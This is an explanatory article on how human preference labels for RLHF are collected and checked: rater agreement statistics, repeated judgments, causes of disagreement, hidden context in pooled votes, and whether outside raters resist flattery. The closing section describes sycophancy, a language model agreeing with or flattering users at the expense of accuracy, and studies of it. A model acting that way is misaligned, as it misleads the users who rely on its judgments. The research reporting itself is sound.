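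Many tasks have no such test. An article on 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on having professionals write detailed criteria for good work in fields such as finance and advertising. On her first project, Katya and several hundred others wrote plausible user requests, an ideal answer to each, and a list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours. The list records the expert's judgment in a form that developers can apply to many answers, whereas a comparison covers only two.

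For more general requests, another AI model can make the comparison. Wang and colleagues describe two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, that used GPT-4 as the rater. They object that the labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgment, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses. Touvron and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 predicted 58.6% of human choices on Meta's helpfulness test, while the reward model trained on Meta's labels predicted 63.2%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so neither point is evidence of how well the models of 2026 would do as raters.

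| Source of the judgment | Suitable task | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A mathematics problem or a program that must run | The problem and the test |
| Written criteria | A financial analysis or an advertisement | The criteria and often an ideal answer |
| AI-generated comparison | A general chat request | Instructions for the AI rater |
| Human comparison | A story, or a request that needs a specialist or a fluent speaker | The choice itself |

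Wang and colleagues argue that human specialists must still be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring them despite having the strongest AI models. The hiring is reasonable evidence that these companies want expert work, but weaker evidence that they want comparisons, since the experts may be writing criteria or difficult prompts. Lambert names prompts and challenging tasks as the other main uses of human data today.

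Laboratories don't disclose how they divide comparisons between humans and AI, and Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's datasets are the largest recent releases of human comparisons, but researchers can't tell from them how much of any leading chatbot's behavior still depends on people like Katya.

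## Checking whether labels record a stable preference

A developer can test the labels it has bought in four main ways. It can have two raters judge the same pair, mix in questions whose answers it already knows, ask a rater the same question again later, or show the same two responses in the opposite order. Careful raters can do badly on some of these tests, and raters who do well on all of them can still choose worse responses in other comparisons.

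### What an agreement rate shows

Raw agreement rates include agreement that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also works with more than two raters or when each rater has judged only some of the items.

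Kappa doesn't measure how often a single label matches the majority view. In the simplest InstructGPT case, 73% agreement means a label matches the majority about 84% of the time, but only if all pairs are equally hard and raters choose independently.

Neither assumption holds in real data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two pairs from OpenAI's 2020 summarization data, each with 22 votes, that split 11–11 and 22–0. A figure of 84% describes neither pair, since the first has no majority and every label on the second matches the majority. Raters also aren't independent. If they share a habit, such as favoring the longer response, they will make the same mistakes and agree more often without being more accurate.

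Chance agreement can be well above 50% when raters give nearly every item the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs met a requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement was also 99.5% because one person accepted every pair, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0. Developers can avoid this problem in two-way comparisons by randomizing which response appears first.

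Some researchers report the correlation between raters' scores, but *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) points out that correlation misses systematic differences between raters. If one rater scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly even though they disagree on every response.

Measured agreement also depends on which comparisons the developer has discarded. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two students compare the responses in each of 720 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.43 for all the pairs. Removing the 13% on which the students differed most raised it to 0.72, although the students were no more reliable than before.

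### Reference answers and repeated questions

Questions with known answers can expose a rater who clicks at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens to a hundred of them, in the same format as the real questions and with answers that are certain. Even 50 questions give only a rough estimate, because a rater who matches the reference answers 84% of the time in the long run could easily score from 74% to 94%. Because the answers must be certain, the test is also limited to easy pairs, and pairs get harder as models improve.

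You can't use a reference answer to tell a thoughtful choice from a coin flip on a pair that would divide good judges evenly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) mathematically compares checking raters against experts with checking them against their own repeated answers. The second method works better when preferences are close to evenly split, because a careful rater may reasonably disagree with an expert but should usually make the same choice twice.

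People don't always choose the same answer when they judge a pair again, even when the question was originally their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared two AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". If all pairs were equally hard, 68% agreement would be consistent with people choosing their usual answer 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

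The sample is small. With 75 judgments, the margin of error is about 11 points, and it is probably larger because only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 32% may have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. Still, these participants knew exactly who the user was, so ignorance of the user can't explain the changes. The researchers then built and tested their reward model using only the "much better" pairs.

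Other judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' responses are, raters scored pairs of responses and later rescored some pairs in reversed order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original, though that is a loose standard on a five-point scale. Different raters' scores correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. Raters can therefore be consistent with themselves while differing from one another, and a developer who measured only agreement between raters would not discover this.

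### Disagreement that is not error

Consistent raters may disagree because they want different things from a response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.89 for the filtered labels in HelpSteer3-Preference.

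The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes, more than one of which could apply to the same pair:

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
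| Taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic problem | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Replies to a prejudiced question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
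| Errors in a response | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses. If a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair that differs in length, the result looks like a preference about length. When three of the researchers independently labeled the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, they agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Asking the original raters the same questions again would help separate preferences from mistakes.

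In theory, a Bradley-Terry reward model should give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues found that it often favors one of them as strongly as if the raters had agreed. They tested whether small differences in score could identify the divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect identification gets 1. On MultiPref, a reward model trained on majority votes got 0.46. Training on every individual label, which keeps the dissent that a majority vote hides, did no better, at 0.44. The reward model may have learned, for example, to score detailed responses higher in general, without learning which requests divide people over detail. A policy trained on these scores would then learn to produce what the majority preferred, even where many raters had objected.

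A reward model trained to predict both the average and the spread of raters' opinions of a response scored 0.62, which is better than guessing but still unreliable. An AI judge didn't solve the problem either, since it picked a winner in 74% of the divisive MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed.

Discarding the pairs that raters disagree on may remove useful training data. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, beating the one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement. The one trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. A reward model may often learn little from unanimous pairs because they are too easy, although this was a single experiment on one task.

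The format of the question also affects the answers. The 33 students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged the same responses twice, once by scoring each one on its own from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two. A student's scores and choices agreed 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. When two different students both chose between responses, they agreed 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered the answers almost as much as changing the person, though after correction for chance, agreement was somewhat higher within a student (0.50) than between students (0.40).

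The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format mostly didn't in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25 out of 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in themselves, which is a stronger claim than their data supports. Only two students judged each pair, so one student's mistake could make a pair look ambiguous, and nobody repeated the task in the same format to show how much answers change even when the format stays the same.

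Language models also labeled the responses. The models tended to agree with one another more than the students did, but they matched the students' choices only moderately. A developer that replaced people with models might therefore see its agreement rate rise even if the labels reflected people's preferences less accurately.

### Answers with no settled view behind them

Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They divide raters' answers into four types:

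- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it.
- A constructed preference is a judgment the rater forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out at that moment.
- A measurement artifact comes from misunderstanding the task or not reading properly.
- A genuine preference usually stays the same when the question comes up again or in different words.

Repeating a question helps to detect non-attitudes, and rewording it helps to detect constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the responses can reveal shortcuts, and asking several questions on one theme can show whether a rater has a coherent position. None of these tests would reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting.

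Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

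These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent answers. The data also consists of scores, and raters' scores can drift, as Ziegler and colleagues saw in 2019. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time.

To test whether rewording a prompt changes people's ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. But only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might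 find real differences between them.

Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This dataset contains no repeated questions, so "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts, and counted raters whose scores varied a lot within themes as inconsistent. But a careful rater could reasonably give 5 to a question about where a famous executive went to college and 95 to a request for a child's school records, although both concern privacy.

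The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes prompts look more harmful. To see how this would affect labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view, with 50 as the dividing line. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The paper's 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two counts (28 out of 150 is 18.7%), though the paper doesn't explain this.

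Li and colleagues also deliberately chose prompts likely to cause disagreement, so majorities would probably flip less often on ordinary prompts. The experiment is good evidence that labels can depend on which raters a developer keeps, but weak evidence that the removed raters had no real views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether this filtering improves a reward model.

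Their advice doesn't depend on the 18.6% figure. They suggest repeating at least 5% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, that means 500 repeats and an extra $250. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is easy if five people each judge 2,000 items. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters averaged only 20 to 30 retained items each, so this many repeats would have nearly doubled the work. NVIDIA could have used fewer repeats to estimate the consistency of the whole group, but not of each rater.

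### How raters read, and what sways them

Raters don't always read everything they judge. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of responses, with three people judging each pair. The text stayed blurred except where the rater moved the mouse, which let the researchers track what each person read. Raters skipped more words near the end of a response, particularly in responses they rejected. Skipping can be sensible if the opening is already bad, but raters could miss a serious error or an important warning in the last paragraph.

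Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25. Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed had more often gone back and forth between the two responses and read slightly more slowly. A rule against very fast answers would therefore probably not have removed most of the disagreement. Close attention didn't guarantee a sensible choice. One rater, judging answers about flavoring beef patties, lingered on a claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and chose the answer that contained it. The mouse tracking may also have changed how people read, since some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down.

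Measuring agreement among raters won't reveal a habit that pushes many of them the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examines nearly 50,000 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The preferred responses were about 20% longer on average. People also favored bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for longer responses in another set of human choices. The effect can be much larger when there is little else to judge. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, where each output was one to five emojis, length explained almost all the apparent differences in quality between systems.

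The paper on *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's website for comparing chatbots, adds that the opening of a response can influence people too much. It treats many of these effects as tendencies in human judgment rather than labeling errors, which makes them hard to remove during collection. Longer or better-organized answers are also sometimes really better. To find out what raters are responding to, a developer has to change one feature and leave the rest alone:

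- **Length:** Add sentences to a response that only repeat its content, then pair it with the original. Raters who keep choosing the padded version are not rewarding extra information.
- **Formatting:** Show the same words as plain paragraphs and as a bulleted list with bold text. This works best for content that gains nothing from a list.
- **Position:** Repeat some pairs in the same order and others in reverse. If raters change their choice 30% of the time in both cases, they are inconsistent but position has no visible effect. If they change it 45% of the time after a reversal, position matters.
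- **Opening text:** Put the same error near the start of one copy and near the end of another, then compare how often raters penalize it.

de Langis and colleagues found no overall preference for the first or second response. An even split could still hide some raters who favor the left side and others who favor the right, so developers should check individuals too. An uneven split doesn't prove bias either. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they had also given the first responses higher scores when judging each one separately.

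### Which check fits the rater's role

Disagreement doesn't always count against the labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that it depends on the raters' role. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different check:

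| Role | Coyne's example | Suitable check | What high agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Comparison with the developers' own answers | Raters may have learned the developers' standard |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Relevant expertise and agreement among raters | The answer may be right, unless raters share a mistake |
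| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | A representative sample | The community may largely agree |
| Authority | Should the model take a position on a disputed election? | Fair and representative selection | Nothing about whether the raters had the right to decide |

InstructGPT's researchers hired raters partly for agreeing with them, which makes sense if raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgment. If raters are meant to represent the public, the same test excludes dissenters whose views should count. Coyne therefore advises against using reference answers or agreement between raters to check people who represent a community's views or act with authority.

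A developer that wants to know a community's views can still check whether the overall result is reproducible. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, and the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The estimates matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. The halves can match even when individuals disagree a great deal, for example if both show the same 60–40 split. A bias most people share would also appear in both halves, so this check doesn't test whether the preferences are wise.

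Many instructions don't make clear whose standard raters should apply. OpenAI asked raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne says could mean following company policy, community standards or the rater's own judgment. Two careful raters might then disagree because they are answering different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement in RLHF but doesn't test the idea. A developer could test it by giving one group of raters the usual instructions, telling another group whose standard to apply, and comparing how often raters within each group agree.

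Paying people to compare responses doesn't give them authority in Coyne's sense. They would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to accept their decisions even when it disagreed. Forty contractors chosen partly because their judgments matched the researchers' meet neither condition. They can apply the researchers' judgment to more comparisons or provide evidence, including about what a stranger who typed a short prompt probably wanted. Asking a rater the same question again would show whether their guess about that stranger is stable, but not whether it is correct.

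## When raters do not know the user or the setting

InstructGPT's raters mostly ranked answers to requests that strangers had written. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters had to guess what the writer meant and where the answer would appear, so the researchers stopped asking them to mark "potentially harmful" outputs.

In the paper's example of toxic text, the better response depends on the setting. A customer asks for ten insulting comments about a coworker, and one response contains ten realistic insults while the other contains ten mild jokes. The jokes are better if the text will appear in a company's chatbot, but the insults are better if the customer is building an abuse detector, which has to learn from realistic examples. The prompt is identical in both cases, so a rater cannot work out which response to choose, however carefully they read.

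The researchers replaced the question about harm with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters can answer these more easily, but the one about a customer assistant removes the uncertainty only by assuming a setting. A rater who imagines a customer assistant will mark the insults as inappropriate even when the person who asked for them is building the detector.

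### How pooled comparisons count votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Their example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company trains it on the choices of its customers, most of whom have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

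In this example, the users themselves make the choices, and each chooses correctly for their own situation. The harm comes from pooling their choices without recording who made them.

A case with numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 point for 90 users and worse by 20 points for 10 users. If each user chooses for themselves, A wins 90% of the comparisons. But its average effect, compared with B, is

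$$\frac{90 \times 1 - 10 \times 20}{100} = -1.1$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The difference would still be 2.2 if A were only 2 points worse for the 10 users, which would make A better on average by 0.7. It would also be 2.2 if A were 2,000 points worse for them, because the choices are the same in all three cases.

Reinforcement learning can then make the model give the majority's preferred response almost every time. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{2.2/\beta}$. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response and β is 1, the trained policy writes A 90% of the time. If β is 0.1, it writes A about 3.5 billion times as often as B, so the 10 users almost always get the response that harms them.

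Detached raters could make this worse. If they all picture a typical user, they choose A every time, and the data loses the 10% of dissenting labels that might have prompted someone to investigate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that can differ from a majority vote. Here, a response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula makes each response's predicted wins match its actual wins, so a response that wins more often overall gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score, conditions that real projects only approximate.

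Suppose 100 users ask for a dinner recipe, and the candidates are steak, bean chili and plain rice. Sixty users eat meat and rank them in that order. The other forty are vegetarians who prefer chili, then rice, then steak. Steak beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Chili beats steak 40% of the time and rice 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores chili highest, although most users prefer steak. Without rice among the candidates, steak would have scored highest.

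Chili may be a reasonable compromise here, but a response's score depends partly on which other responses raters compared it with. Raters could also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the meat eaters all pretended to prefer rice to chili, chili's average would fall to 40% and steak would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that counting votes ranks responses by average benefit if hidden context affects every response in the same random way. A rater's passing mood might come close to meeting this condition. The condition fails when one response carries a rare but serious risk, as in the case with 90 and 10 users. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

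One remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that hidden context may be affecting people's choices. Researchers tested this approach using Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A single-score model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of these prompts. For a model that predicted ranges and judged each response by the bottom of its range, the figure was 13%. This model correctly predicted which ordinary responses people found more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the single-score model.

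This result is promising, but the researchers tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them, and the hidden context was which of two instructions the rater had received. A range of scores can show that users disagree about response A, but not whether the 10 who reject it would lose 2 points or 2,000.

### Giving raters the missing context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) supplied context that raters may lack. They started with 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test language models. Three AI models all judged that 1,881 of these needed more context. For each one, AI models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For the request "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes".

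The researchers then collected 2,700 human judgments. Three people judged each pair of responses in one of three conditions: without context, with context for the raters only, or with context for both the raters and the models that wrote the responses. The table shows how often individual judgments matched the majority choice.

| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
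|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% | 74% | 74% |

The middle column is the best test of how missing context affects raters, because the responses were the same as in the first column and only the raters' information changed. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Of the three increases in the last column, only the one for Claude and Llama was significant. The percentages also make agreement look stronger than it was, because three people flipping coins would match their own majority 75% of the time, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie. So even with context, these raters agreed only modestly.

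Giving human raters the context did not by itself change which model they preferred in any of the three pairings. Their preferred model changed in two pairings, but only when the models also received the context and wrote different responses. AI judges given the context changed their preferred model in all three pairings, even though the responses stayed the same. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check the listed requirements more systematically, whereas people often call a tie when both responses meet them well enough.

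The experiment doesn't show whether context brought raters' choices closer to what the users wanted, because AI models invented the context and nobody asked the people who wrote the requests. The raters given context also had to mark whether each response met each requirement before choosing, which may have raised agreement by itself. With only 100 requests per pairing, the study could easily have missed a real change in which model people preferred.

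A newer study found a larger effect, but on safety scores instead of choices. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the user in a profile.

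Answers scored without a user profile averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when scored for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or rose by about a point. A judge that pictures an ordinary person when it has no context would produce this pattern. For example, advice to eat much less might be fine for most people who ask about losing weight but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

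The researchers also tested whether users could fix the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from a profile to the question and collected new answers. With five facts, the average score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the score from a judge who hadn't seen the profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to share, and using one list or the other made no significant difference to the scores.

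Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the AI judge against human experts, so the exact size of the drop means little. The judge may mark down any advice after reading about someone's debts and illness. More importantly for RLHF, lower scores don't necessarily change a comparison. If two answers both fall from 5 to 3, the rater's choice stays the same. Missing context makes a comparison wrong only when knowing it would reverse the order, and this study didn't measure how often that happens.

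### Comparing users with outside raters

Asking users and outsiders to judge the same conversation is a more direct test than comparing raters who have context with raters who don't, as the studies above do. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 39 paid participants, who had 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Participants described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the other half. After each conversation, they rated it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how much they liked it. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and gave ratings as if they had been the user.

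Users' and outsiders' ratings of how much they liked a conversation correlated at 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking. In one conversation, a participant excited about moving out west mentioned making "a big move in 2 weeks". The chatbot replied, "That's exciting! How are you feeling about it?" Outsiders gave the conversation an average of 3.67, but the participant gave it 1.

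Both correlations are uncertain because the samples were small, with plausible ranges of about −0.14 to 0.40 for the 50 emotional conversations and 0.07 to 0.58 for the 46 informational ones. The outsiders also disagreed among themselves, with an alpha below 0.25 on every quality. If alpha were exactly 0.25, the average of three outsiders would have a reliability of about 0.5, and its correlation with even a perfectly consistent user could not exceed about 0.7. Random disagreement among outsiders therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it if their alpha was near 0.25.

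Outsiders might do better at comparisons than at these ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that the exact scores outsiders gave to conversations with recommendation systems were almost useless individually, largely because some raters were consistently stricter than others. But the raters agreed moderately on which conversations were better. Comparisons avoid the problem of strictness, so 0.14 and 0.35 may understate how well outsiders could choose between two responses for a user. The figures may also be low because Numaya and colleagues studied social conversation, where personal taste matters a great deal. An outsider's judgment of a spreadsheet formula would probably be closer to the user's.

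A study of comparisons would also need to measure how consistent users are. If users make their usual choice about 80% of the time, as the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, even an outsider who knew every user's usual preference would match only about 80% of their choices. Agreement of 70% between users and outsiders would therefore be much closer to the best achievable result than it appears.

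### Describing the user or asking the user

Developers could attach a description of the user to each prompt. This can solve the case with 90 and 10 users, but only if the rater, the reward model and the policy all receive the description. The reward model can then learn that A is better for one group and B for the other, and the policy can give each group the right response. This raises the average outcome by 0.9 points compared with giving everyone B, whereas giving everyone A lowers it by 1.1. If only the rater sees the description, it becomes hidden context, and the reward model again scores responses by how often raters choose them.

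Reading a description of the user takes raters extra time, and the description may contain information that the user doesn't want strangers to see. Raters may also find it hard to put themselves in someone else's place. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people judged responses from the point of view of a described user. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on prompts personalized for that user. The margins of error were 15 and 43 points, so the real drop could be much smaller. Still, the raters' comments support the explanation that agreement fell because they had to read longer responses, keep track of more requirements and apply preferences they might not share.

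Developers could instead have the person who wrote the prompt choose between the responses, since that person knows what they meant and often where they will use the answer. Raters who wrote their own prompts for Anthropic and Meta knew what they meant, but they didn't necessarily need the answers. For example, a rater might ask about knee surgery as part of the job without needing an operation.

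Even comparisons from real users have the vote-counting problem, as the Pell Grant example shows. To avoid it, developers would have to record the circumstances that affect each choice and give them to the model, or train the model to ask about them. Raters can reward a question such as "What is your family's income?" only if it appears among the candidate responses.

### Asking raters to speak for themselves

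Some projects recruit a wider range of people, ask each rater which response they prefer themselves instead of having them guess what a stranger wants, and record who made each choice. One example is PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, which has 1,500 raters and 27,172 comparisons according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English.

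In Community Alignment, raters chose among four responses at each step of a conversation. They wrote all the prompts except some of the opening ones, which were supplied. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions divide. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so a personalized reward model has more data on each rater. Raters also explained 44% of their choices.

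If developers record who made each choice, a model can use some of the context that would otherwise be hidden. A developer could train separate reward models for different groups, or give more weight to people whom a topic particularly affects, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested for minority groups. But developers can't tell from a rater's country, age and gender whether the rater has hypertension or is building an abuse detector. They learn more from these datasets about whose taste a choice reflects than about the situation in which someone will use the answer.

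Recruiting different raters also achieves little if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater has to choose one of them, and the label looks like a preference for secular comfort.

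To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among responses that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, ranging from traditional to secular and from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on personal expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and personal expression, and they matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Only 15% of sets of four independently generated responses included one that leaned toward traditional values.

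To address this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional option rose to 60%. They used this approach for Community Alignment. In a separate test on PRISM's prompts, models fine-tuned on varied responses learned to favor whichever values the researchers chose, and beat the original models about 70–90% of the time. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses won close to 50% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the test shows that varied responses make these preferences easier to learn, but not that people would prefer the trained models.

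Community Alignment's raters are paid workers from a data-labeling platform. Community Alignment balanced a subset of 2,215 of them by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. A rater given a prompt about grief may not be grieving, so the reply they think they would prefer may differ from the one they would want after a death.

### Whether outsiders resist flattery better

Distance between the rater and the user may also have an advantage. A person who asks whether their business plan is good may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, while an outside rater has no pride at stake. Outside raters might therefore do less to encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

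Psychological research supports part of this argument. *Sincere praise and flattery* reports an experiment in which faces on a screen gave participants different kinds of feedback. Participants recognized the flattery, but it still made them happier than neutral feedback did and made them like the face more. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites a meta-analysis in which flattery improved people's opinion of the flatterer, and studies that found similar effects when the flatterer was a computer. This is good evidence that flattery influences the person who receives it, but it doesn't show that an outsider would notice the flattery or choose the more honest response.

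Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders notice a related behavior in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. The model endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame more often when it responded as a friend. Ninety-four American adults with no clinical role then judged 90 of the responses, with about three people reading each one.

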